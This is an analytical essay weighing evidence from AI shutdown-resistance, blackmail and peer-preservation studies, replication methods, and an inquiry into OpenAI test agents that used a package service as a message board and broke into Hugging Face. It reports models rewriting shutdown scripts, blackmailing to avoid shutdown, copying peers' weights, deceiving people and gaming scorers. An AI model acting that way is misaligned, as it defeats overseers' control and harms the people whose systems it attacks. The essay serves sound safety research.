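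Palisade tested the survival explanation more directly. Replacing "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. A warning that the computer held the model's only copy, and that it would "never run again" after a shutdown, increased resistance in every model tested. A preference for survival would explain this increase, but so would a model treating the scenario as science fiction and playing a role in it. Palisade itself thought the models probably inferred that the situation was fictional.

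A commenter who writes as nostalgebraist then ran a version that separates these explanations better. He proposed that the models behave as if an unseen grader will score them at the end, as in training. He rewrote the prompt to say that the model earns points for solving problems until a shutdown notice arrives, and after that only for shutting down. Across four set-ups with o3, o4-mini and codex-mini, the models avoided shutdown once in 400 runs. With a line like "you will never run again" added, they avoided it four times in 400, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

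He had adjusted the prompt while watching o4-mini and codex-mini, so their results partly reflect his tuning. o3 is the fairer test, and it complied in all 200 runs. The experiment suggests that the threat of permanent shutdown has little effect once the model has a clear reason to count shutdown as success. But, as with Google DeepMind's test, a preference that a good prompt overrides might still determine what the model does under a bad one.

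The models' own explanations helped less. When Palisade asked them to explain the sabotage, their answers often attributed it to following the developer's instructions over the user's. If that were the reason, moving the shutdown instruction into the developer's prompt should have reduced the sabotage, but the sabotage increased. Headlines about a "survival drive" also go further than Palisade's team did, since one of its researchers told a commenter that the team had come away thinking such a drive was not a good explanation of the results.

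Part of the remaining disagreement is about theory, and more runs of the same test would not settle it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so systems with quite different goals will tend to resist shutdown. A critic of the Google DeepMind analysis argued that the model in the maths test reasoned this way when it recognised that it couldn't finish if it was off, and acted on that. On this view, an instruction that stops the behaviour fixes only one case. One of the researchers replied that pursuing the task in the prompt, by whatever steps seem necessary, is much less alarming than pursuing a goal that persists across conversations. He thought that operators can avoid the worst outcomes if they can set a model's goals and limits in plain language.

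The critic and the researcher agreed that a general statement such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user" would probably not stop the sabotage. The critic took this as a sign that prompts can only fix problems someone has already thought of. The researcher thought the model would fail because it couldn't tell what the user wanted in such a strange situation. Both explanations fit the same result, so a test to tell them apart would have to vary how obvious the user's intention was.

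Thorstad instead asks whether these findings support the fear that advanced AI could resist a shutdown even when its actions would lead to catastrophe. He thinks they support it very little, because the test involves no serious harm and covers only one task, one model out of thirteen accounts for most of the resistance under clear instructions, and further clarification removed the behaviour in Google DeepMind's runs. These are good objections to that inference, but the point about one model is somewhat overstated, because o3's higher rate probably comes from the system prompt, where developers normally put their rules. As for the single task, Palisade Research has since tried the test on a physical robot, which is a second setting but from the same group. In February 2026 it reported that an explicit instruction reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

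The evidence that the behaviour occurred is strong. Palisade published its code and unfiltered transcripts, and researchers at a company whose own model was among those tested saw similar behaviour. It is also well established that prompts change the rate. The controlled comparisons are fairly strong evidence against a strong, general wish to survive in the models Google DeepMind tested, and they favour an excessive pull towards finishing the task as the motive. They can't exclude a weak preference for staying on, and they provide less evidence about Grok 4.

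People who cite the study often skip this distinction. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reasonably cites the study as one of several experimental demonstrations that an AI agent can act against the mechanism meant to halt it. Anthropic co-founder Clark summarised the May results under the line "Increasingly smart systems really want to preserve themselves". Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* (December 2025) reports that Representative Scott Perry cited the group in a House hearing as showing that an AI "has chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of its programmers. Both statements are claims about motive, but Palisade concedes in the same document that behavioural research mostly produces existence proofs and reveals less than it would like about why models act as they do.

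### Lessons from a chimp

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a broader case against this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers raised chimpanzees almost as their own children and collected impressive moments, such as a chimp named Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace had hoped to succeed with his own chimp, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. The excitement collapsed after Terrace reviewed video of their sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

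The paper criticizes research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and using mentalistic language, which attributes beliefs, wishes and intentions to models.

Summerfield and colleagues' point about controls is the most useful for shutdown tests. They argue that perfect behaviour is the wrong baseline because any model sometimes errs. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, for example, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which could simply be bad ones. A proper comparison would measure how often the same behaviour occurs without the supposed motive.

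They also suggest that much of the alarm comes from the story around a test. A model told to recommend one dessert, then told that another is better, may waver between the two, and nobody would call that dangerous. A model told both to solve problems and to shut down may be wavering in the same way. An operator could check by giving the model a script that ends the problem set early without switching off a machine. If the model edited that script as often as the shutdown script, the shutdown itself would have little to do with the behaviour.

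Palisade's work holds up fairly well. The group reported counts for every model, compared versions with and without the key instruction, and published its data. Its later study appeared in a journal, whereas Summerfield and colleagues could find no peer review for any of the main scheming papers they discussed in July 2025. The wavering explanation fits the first prompts but fits Grok 4's behaviour badly, since Palisade had told the model which instruction should take priority. The complaint about language is stronger. One commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* objected that "sabotage" implies malice and asked why Palisade didn't call it a bug. A Palisade researcher replied that getting a maths problem wrong is an ordinary malfunction, while rewriting the shutdown program is a specific and surprising one that deserves its own word. That seems fair, provided readers take "sabotage"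 to describe the act.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses more cautious wording. It has a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. It calls a preference for KEEP "self-preservation-like" and adds that the preference doesn't demonstrate a motive or an intention.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several objections. One is that anecdotes are good enough for people who worry about the worst case. They reply that when a tennis player calls a good serve out, that one call doesn't show whether the player cheated or made a mistake. They are right that a single case can't establish a tendency, but it can show that a behavior occurs. Another objection is that the danger is so great that researchers should accept weaker evidence. They answer that the stakes should not affect how anyone assesses the evidence,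 and that work that isn't credible damages the whole field. A government can still take precautions based on weak evidence, as long as nobody calls the evidence strong.

They partly accept a third objection, which is that models improve every few months, so a study that includes every possible control may appear too late to matter. They agree that releasing a study early is sometimes justified, but think researchers have come to favor speed too much.

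### Blackmail and loyalty

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is probably the most widely repeated study of this kind. In its best-known scenario, which Thorstad describes, Claude had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then ran such scenarios on 16 models from several developers.

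Anthropic's study is stronger evidence than an anecdote because it found harmful behaviour in models from every major developer it tested and included some comparisons. A commenter on the Google DeepMind analysis pointed out that models seemed to resist shutdown even when Anthropic had given them no specific goal, which an explanation based only on conflicting instructions would not predict. This result is the most important difference from Palisade's test.

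But Summerfield and colleagues note that the scenario, by Anthropic's own account, ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. This design is acceptable for showing that a model can produce blackmail, but it gives almost no information about how often a model would do so in an office where it could also write to someone else or do nothing.

Palisade mentions another comparison, in which models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. This is evidence against the suspicion that they were only acting for the test, but it is inconclusive because Anthropic did not assign those beliefs. Whatever led a model to write "this is real" may also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic's later experiment on the PyPI incident tests this question better because researchers changed the evidence and then watched the behaviour.

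The study's wording is its least well-supported part. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's summary, in which Anthropic defines agentic misalignment as models that "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions" and claims that the behaviours came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". A chain of thought that weighs up the blackmail is some evidence for this causal claim, but a well-written story about a scheming machine could contain similar reasoning. Anthropic did state in the same summary that it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

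*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, examined how models respond to the shutdown of another model rather than their own. It tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the news site DIGIT, the tests were set in a fake company called OpenBrain. One agent had to evaluate another's performance or manage the server that held the other's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, for example by introducing errors into their answers, disabling a shutdown process or copying the weights elsewhere.

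The abstract gives rates of "up to 99%", the maximum across models and conditions, but DIGIT reported a general rate of 99 percent. To interpret any of these rates, a reader needs results from the same task with nothing at stake for the other agent, because a model that grades a colleague too kindly may grade everyone that way.

Potter and colleagues varied the relationship between the agents. Models protected both cooperative and uncooperative peers, but protected the cooperative ones more often. This shows that the history researchers supply causally affects the behaviour. It doesn't establish the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that models "pursue unassigned goals". A model could also be applying the ordinary human norm against getting a helpful colleague destroyed, in a case where its operators don't want it to.

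A control experiment by other researchers makes this reading more plausible. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, which also repeated the main tests, replaced the AI agent with a human employee who might lose their job. Protection did not differ significantly between humans and AI agents. This result does not support the idea that AI systems are especially loyal to their own kind, though it does not prove that they protect both equally.

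Dawn Song, who worked on the original study, wrote on X that the agents had "spontaneously deceived" people to protect their peers. "Spontaneously" is the sort of word Summerfield and colleagues object to, since the researchers had built the situation and supplied the history. Duke University's *im sorry hal i cant say that* (2026) is more careful, reporting that Song and her colleagues do not infer sentience or friendship. It suggests that models may have absorbed human attitudes to loyalty, or may treat deleting a useful agent as a harm their safety training forbids.

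One recent design tests motive more directly than either study. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model decides whether new software should replace old. In one version the model is the old software, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. If it invents costs of switching when its own place is at risk, and dismisses equivalent costs when it stands to gain, those costs can't be the reason for its answer. A shutdown test could do the same by having the model decide whether to let the script stop its own process in one version, and another program doing the same maths problems in the other. If it protected both equally, the unfinished task would be the likelier motive. If it protected only itself, self-preservation would become a much more plausible explanation, although a model playing the part of a machine that wants to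 live would produce the same result.

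## Repeating a test: what replication has shown and what it needs

Palisade and Google DeepMind each ran the shutdown test with code they wrote themselves. Anyone who doubts their results can repeat the test, but how much a second result adds depends on what changed between the two tests.

The closest repeat uses the same code and model, and changes only who runs the test and when. A team can also run the same code on a new model, to see whether the behaviour is specific to the old one. Or it can test the same claim in a new environment, with different tasks, prompts and shutdown mechanisms.

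| What changes | What a matching result supports | What a different result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team and the date | The event happened, and its rate is about right for those settings | The first result was luck or a mistake, the second team missed a setting, or the developer changed the model |
| The model | The behaviour is not peculiar to one model | The models differ, and the first result may still be right |
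| The environment | The behaviour does not depend on the quirks of one test, so it is more likely to occur outside tests too | The first result came from a quirk, or the new test fails to provoke the behaviour |

When a test is rebuilt in a new environment, its rates need not match the original's. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown at very different rates in Palisade's test and Google DeepMind's rebuilt version, but in both, an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance. The rebuilt test therefore supports the claim that the instruction reduces resistance, but does little to verify Palisade's rates.

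*ShutdownMod* (2026) moves further from the maths problems by taking recorded runs of AI agents, from two agent benchmarks and logs of real developers' work, and inserting a shutdown request partway through. The researchers tested seven models, including Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their harness lets the agent verify a digital signature on the request, so it can tell a genuine order to stop from text an attacker planted. Gemini had often suspected that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The signature weakens that innocent explanation of resistance, but it doesn't show the model that the situation is real.

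Repeating a test gives no evidence about why something happened unless someone also changes a suspected cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) did both with 208 sessions in which an agent had caused harm. The same model caused harm in fewer than three of five repeats for only 14 sessions, so very few were rare slips. The researchers also edited the sessions, and for 118 they found at least one edit that removed the harm. In 94 of those, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. No edit removed the harm in the other 90 of the 208 sessions, which shows that a behaviour can be repeatable and still lack an explanation.

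### A one-week rerun of Palisade's test

In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project sprint reran Palisade's test and wrote it up for BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety. They ran the version of the public code behind Palisade's paper in Inspect, a free framework for AI evaluations. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini, with 100 runs in each of two conditions.

The first condition kept Palisade's prompts, including an instruction in the system prompt to allow a shutdown even if the model hadn't finished. o4-mini got around the shutdown in about 15 percent of runs, with a 95 percent interval of 8 to 22 percent. Palisade had found 23.4 percent in 1,000 runs, with an interval of 20.9 to 26.1.

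The participant thought this gap unsurprising for such a small sample. That is fair, but it is a close call, because a gap at least this large would turn up only about one time in 18 if the true rates were equal. OpenAI may also have changed the model in the meantime, and the write-up identifies it only as "o4-mini", without a dated version. With a little over 200 runs instead of 100, the test would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

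In the second condition, the participant put Google DeepMind's clarified prompts into Palisade's environment, and o4-mini never resisted. A fall from 15 in 100 to zero is far too large to be luck. Google DeepMind had tried these prompts only in its own rebuilt environment, so an unnoticed difference from Palisade's might have produced the perfect compliance. The rerun makes that unlikely for o4-mini. But the participant changed the system prompt, the user prompt and the framing of the questions together, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

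The evaluation software gave a standard error of 0.0 for this result, and the participant concluded that the new prompts fully eliminate resistance, but 100 runs without resistance can't establish that.

The test scores a run by looking for a file that appears only if the model has interfered with the shutdown, so it could miss a failed attempt. The participant was therefore right to check the transcripts too, in which o4-mini acknowledged the warning, stopped, and did not try to inspect the script. The scoring code also marks a run "correct" when the model resists, so anyone who reused the data and assumed the usual meaning would mistake 15 percent resistance for 85 percent resistance.

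BlueDot's participant acknowledged that the test used a small sample, only one model, and a less strict success rule than Google DeepMind's. They also noted that they had not varied the shutdown mechanism or had a user push the model towards resisting. They warned that resistance might return in more realistic or higher-stakes settings, and suggested follow-up tests that put the model under more pressure, disguise the shutdown as a system fault, or have the user urge the model to save its work.

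Neither Palisade nor Google DeepMind controlled these runs, so they independently confirm that o4-mini sometimes resists shutdown under the first prompts and that the clarified prompts stop, or nearly stop, the resistance. The participant also took the result as evidence that ambiguous instructions, rather than self-preservation, caused the resistance. The result does support that explanation, but only modestly, because the rerun, like Google DeepMind's own test, can't rule out a weak preference for staying on.

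### Two Beijing evaluators, two DeepSeek models

Late in 2026, two evaluators in Beijing published shutdown results for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The headline figures were almost identical, but that alone does not make one a replication of the other.

Fangcun AI, a safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, put V4.1 Flash-1017 through 34 evaluations. According to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. It did so in 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

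Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, tested a larger model, V4 Pro 0813, in an environment containing a script that would switch the model off once a task was done. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that without added guardrails, the model disabled the script in 40 percent of relevant runs, in one case by rewriting it to print "shutdown suppressed". With DeepSeek's guardrails on, the rate was 12 percent.

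| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4.1 Flash-1017 | V4 Pro 0813 |
| Payment from DeepSeek | None | A fee, fixed in advance |
| Higher rate | 39%, after a bare warning | 40%, without guardrails |
| Lower rate | 2%, when told to allow shutdown | 12%, with guardrails |
| What the evaluator changed | The instruction | The safeguards around the model |

The models differ in design, not just size. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, lists six features that distinguish V4.1 from V4, including a new arrangement of its layers. The lower rates also come from different changes. Fangcun's 2 percent measures how the model behaves when given a clear instruction, while Concordia's 12 percent measures how well DeepSeek's safeguards contain it, so neither figure is evidence that the other change works better or worse than it appeared to.

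Even the higher rates may measure different things. In Google DeepMind's experiment, three models always complied when the shutdown came after they had submitted their work. If V4 Pro had finished everything, its 40 percent rate would be hard to explain as an attempt to complete the task. But Faisal says the model "kept working" after it rewrote the script, so perhaps more tasks remained. The prompts would resolve this, but Faisal notes that Concordia's public summary omits them, along with the number of cases and the model's permissions.

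The Reuters report gives no run counts for Fangcun either. If the 2 percent is a share of runs rounded to the nearest whole percent, Fangcun needed at least 41 runs in that condition, since 1 in 41 is 2.4 percent. With 41 runs in each condition, 39 percent would be 16 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of 26 to 54 percent. The fall to 2 percent would still be much too large to be explained by chance.

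Concordia's figures could come from smaller batches. The smallest equal batches that give 40 and 12 percent have 25 runs each, with resistance in 10 runs without guardrails and 3 with them. The true rates could then be anywhere from 23 to 59 percent without guardrails and from 4 to 30 percent with them, so the guardrails might have little effect. With 1,000 runs in each batch, the ranges would be 37 to 43 percent and 10 to 14 percent, and the effect would be clear. A reader can't tell from the summary which case describes the study.

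The match between 39 and 40 percent means very little. If Fangcun had found 10 percent and Concordia 70, the two tests would still support the same limited claim, that at least two DeepSeek models sometimes disable a shutdown mechanism. That claim is fairly well supported because two organisations reached it separately. Fangcun's results also resemble Palisade's for o3. A plain instruction has now had a large effect on models from several developers, and that finding is much more dependable than any individual rate.

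In both tests, the models may have recognised that they were being evaluated, and agreement between the results doesn't remove this weakness. Fangcun cautioned that its model often seemed to recognise an evaluation, and Faisal reports signs of this in 80 percent of Concordia's unguarded shutdown runs. Concordia regarded these signs as an early warning that did not invalidate the results, but advised against reading the scores as a direct guide to real-world behaviour.

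*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot control, found the same tendency in V4.1 Flash. The model's reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 255 of 660 hazardous episodes (39 percent) and 204 of 660 harmless ones (31 percent), so danger was not the main cause of suspicion. The researchers then had the same reasoning relabelled twice, once with a broader definition of suspicion and once with both that definition and a different grader model. The 39 percent figure became 42 and 40 percent, respectively, which makes a grading error unlikely.

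### Who paid, and on what terms

Fangcun says that DeepSeek gave it no funding, free computing resources or non-public access. It used the interface that any customer can buy.

Concordia AI worked for DeepSeek, but its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that payment did not depend on the outcome. According to Metro Libre, which cites the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek had committed to these terms. The commitment matters because an evaluator who knows that the client could block a report may soften it even if the client never objects. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026) gives the same terms, but both accounts rely on Concordia's word.

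These terms protect the findings from DeepSeek's editing. As a consultancy, Concordia still has an interest in being hired again, though the headline rate of 40 percent suggests that it did not suppress the result for that reason. Fangcun is more independent of DeepSeek but has commercial ties of its own. Metro Libre reports that Fangcun had worked with Tencent, another Chinese developer, on a review of Tencent's Hy4 model. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*) that the company wanted to highlight problems common to large models and was not claiming that DeepSeek's were special.

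### What a second team needs

BlueDot's participant finished in a week because Palisade had published nearly everything. A proper rerun requires:

- the exact model version, with its date and, for downloaded models, the numerical precision of the weights
- the sampling settings, such as temperature (how much chance affects the choice of each word), the token limit and the level of reasoning effort
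- every prompt, including the system prompt and any automatic messages from the harness
- the harness code in the version that produced the results
- the tools and permissions the model had
- the rule for counting a success
- the number of runs, both planned and completed
- all the transcripts, including those of failed and discarded runs.

Dates are a simple check on the first item. Fangcun tested between 4 and 25 October, but it had no private access, and DeepSeek did not release the 1017 version until 17 October. Fangcun may have spent the first two weeks testing the older V4 models that it used for comparison. If it tested an earlier V4.1 Flash in that time, the 39 percent figure could combine results from two versions. A dated list of runs would show which models it tested in those weeks.

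A team repeating a test can easily overlook reasoning effort. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's technical report, describes a setting that lets users trade accuracy for lower cost. If the second team uses a different level from the first, it is testing the same weights under different conditions. A model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to arrive at the idea of editing a script, or at reasons not to.

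Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness but doesn't guarantee identical results. In *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, repeat runs at temperature zero agreed at rates of only 0.78 to 0.90. If most runs of a prompt do come out alike at this setting, 100 of them contain much less information than 100 independent runs, and the usual confidence interval will be too narrow.

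When a rerun produces a different result, the second team first has to rule out a mistake of its own. CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models, used a good method for this when it evaluated the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the model on processors it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. If the score had been much lower, the set-up would probably have been the cause. A team rerunning a shutdown test could similarly reproduce one published rate before changing anything.

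CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because the system prompts, token budgets and software around the model differ. If such differences can change scores on a standard programming test, they can easily change the rate measured in a shutdown test.

### How many runs

Suppose a developer says that a new version has reduced shutdown sabotage from 7 percent to 1 percent, and a second team wants to check. It first chooses two error rates. The significance level, usually 5 percent, is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80 percent, is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. With p₁ = 0.07, p₂ = 0.01 and their average p = 0.04, a standard formula for the number of runs in each condition is:

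n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

= (1.96 × 0.277 + 0.84 × 0.274)² / 0.06²

= 0.598 / 0.0036, or about 166

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The team therefore needs about 332 runs, 166 of each version. The formula is an approximation that is less accurate when successes are rare, and a more cautious version gives nearly 200 runs of each. With 100 runs of each, as in Palisade's first batches, the power would be only about 58 percent, so the team would miss a real sevenfold improvement about two times in five.

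Confirming that a behaviour occurs at all takes far fewer runs. If the true rate is 7 percent, 42 runs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. A team that tries 30 runs and sees no cases hasn't refuted the original claim, because that would happen about 11 percent of the time even if the claim were right.

### What gets in the way

The tested model may no longer exist. *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek offered a test version of V4.1 Flash for a limited period in September 2026. Once a developer withdraws such a version, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it. The same is true when a developer updates a model without announcing it or changing its name. In *Masked Erosion*, the researchers partially checked which model they were using by comparing the name they requested with the name a third-party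 interface returned. This catches careless substitutions, but a dishonest reseller can return any name.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, largely avoid this problem. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* offers the dated version that Concordia tested, separately from DeepSeek's own service, and notes that it replaced an earlier preview. CAISI tested that preview, so the two evaluations cover different models despite the shared name. A second team could repeat Concordia's unguarded condition today if it had the prompts. Repeating the guarded condition would be harder because the team would also need DeepSeek's guardrails as they were at the time.

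When a test goes through a developer's own interface, the evaluator sees only the inputs and outputs. The service may add a hidden system prompt or filter the replies, and Palisade's results show how much a system prompt can matter. A second evaluator who uses the same interface a month later can't tell whether the hidden prompt has changed. The developer could help by publishing the prompt or giving each version its own identifier.

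Concordia could publish its shutdown prompts, script and run counts in full while restricting access to the prompts from its biological, chemical and cyber tests. Safety is a good reason to withhold those prompts, especially since people can bypass the model's safeguards (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*), but it hardly applies to the shutdown test.

If a newer model was trained on the published scenarios, a faithful rerun may find less resistance because the model recognizes the test. *ShutdownMod* applies a shutdown request to fresh recordings of agents' work, so evaluators can keep the method public while using new scenarios.

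Money is often a smaller obstacle to replication than it seems. In *Masked Erosion*, a run on GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $0.28, and the researchers limited their use of that model partly because of the cost. At the same price, the 332 runs in the example would cost about $93, and a study as large as Palisade's, with 100,000 trials, would cost $28,000. Longer tasks cost more. Using cheaper models greatly lowers the total, and all of *Masked Erosion*, with more than 40,000 runs, cost under $1,000 in API fees. Staff time is probably the larger expense, especially if the second team has to guess at missing details.

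### Choosing the tests in advance

An exact rerun can still repeat a misleading choice of tests. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro used benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected, and placed the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then around two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick them based on the results. On those benchmarks, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

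Both sets of scores may be accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Someone who repeated only the tests DeepSeek had reported would have confirmed DeepSeek's numbers but missed the gap on PortBench.

An evaluator that commits to a set of tests in advance can still choose ones on which it expects a particular model to do badly. A US government body comparing American and Chinese models will be suspected of this, fairly or not. CAISI's nine benchmarks cover five subjects and most of them are public, which helps. Outsiders also have to trust that the evaluator chose the tests in advance, unless it published the list, or left a dated copy with someone else, before the first run.

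Shutdown tests give an operator even more freedom, since a prompt can be worded in many ways. Suppose the operator tries 20 wordings, with 100 runs of each, on a model that sabotages the script 2 percent of the time under all of them. The chance that at least one wording will produce five or more sabotaged runs is about 65 percent. If the operator publishes only that batch, the reported rate will be at least two and a half times the true rate, and a second team that repeats the wording will probably find less sabotage. The second team might then accuse the operator of a mistake, even though the runs were sound and the results differed because of which batch the operator chose to publish.

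Trying many wordings is still a good way to find failures. To estimate a failure rate, though, the operator should settle the wording and the number of runs before starting a new batch. The runs from the search should be published but excluded from the rate.

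## Investigations after an incident: the developer's records and the victim's

Investigators can't rerun a real break-in to see whether they get the same result, so they have to work from the records it left. The developer usually has the transcripts, and the victim has the logs of the machines that the model attacked. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts, and outside investigators spent six days with OpenAI's records, so this is an unusually good case for comparing what investigators can establish from each set of records.

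### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a specified software weakness and capture a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, with Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages, as the only route out. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that from 8 July about 1,200 agents used this service as a message board. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they traded ideas for tricking the scoring program. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They were running their own code on its servers by the afternoon of 11 July and lost access on 13 July.

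Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew which model had attacked it. OpenAI came forward five days later.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on an OpenAI conference talk to explain how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Each company had apparently found the same credentials in its own records before they shared their findings. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it ties OpenAI's agents to the break-in more firmly than either company's report could alone.

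### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They visited OpenAI's offices three times between 29 July and 16 August and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how badly the agents had compromised anyone's systems and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

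The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. The board's 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators could see what an agent had been trying to do by finding the point in a transcript where it wrote a message.

The set of transcripts was much smaller at first, growing from about 80 to about 285 during the two-day visit originally planned. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much the selection covered, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and only three of those were by writers who appeared in the transcripts. With so few messages, the true share could have been anywhere from 7 to 45 percent, but even at 45 percent, most of the activity was missing.

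The investigators reported this shortfall in their second draft. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25 percent of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30 percent. It invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule that included every ExploitGym run from that week mentioning the board's location.

The extra data changed the findings greatly. Cotra told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day in the building, so a report based on the planned two days would have missed this.

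### How much was still missing

The investigators repeated the sampling on the larger set. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the author of each of 100 random messages. For 93 messages, it found the exact action that wrote the message. For six more, according to the report's text, it found the likely author but not the action. The accompanying table lists seven such messages, so its rows add up to 101. The text and the table both list one message with no identifiable author.

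| What the search found | Messages out of 100 | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| The author | 99 | 94.6–99.8% |
| The author and the exact action | 93 | 86.3–96.6% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, as for the shutdown tests. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote "well over 95%" of the board's messages. That is probably right, but this sample can't quite guarantee it. The second row fits their estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The two rows differ mostly because some transcripts stop too early or lost a stretch when an agent's environment reset. A separate calculation put the loss from resets at 3 to 4 percent.

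A sample of 1,000 messages with the same share of identified authors would have narrowed the first interval to between 98.2 and 99.5 percent. Because an AI agent did the searching, the larger sample would mainly have required more computing.

Random sampling measures how much is missing but not how important it is. One percent of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages is about 630, which could include some of the most revealing ones. The sample also left out the files that agents shared.

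A more serious weakness is that the sample and the rule for choosing most of the transcripts both came from the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could appear only among the roughly 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen earlier for signs of the intrusion. If it was missing from those too, a sample of board messages could not reveal the omission. The investigators knew that agents also communicated in other ways, including through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages that went through Artifactory. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully.

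An investigator could avoid this problem by drawing 100 random actions from Hugging Face's logs and looking for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. An action with no match would point to a missing agent, a gap in a transcript or a false entry. OpenAI did not write Hugging Face's logs, so it could not have influenced the sample by accident or on purpose.

### Rebuilding the times

The investigators needed the time of each action to work out the order of events. The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each run, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions within the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and spaced the other actions evenly between those moments.

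They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within 12 seconds of the hidden time, 99.8 percent were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But the known times tend to cluster, so most of the trials fell in stretches that were easy to reconstruct.

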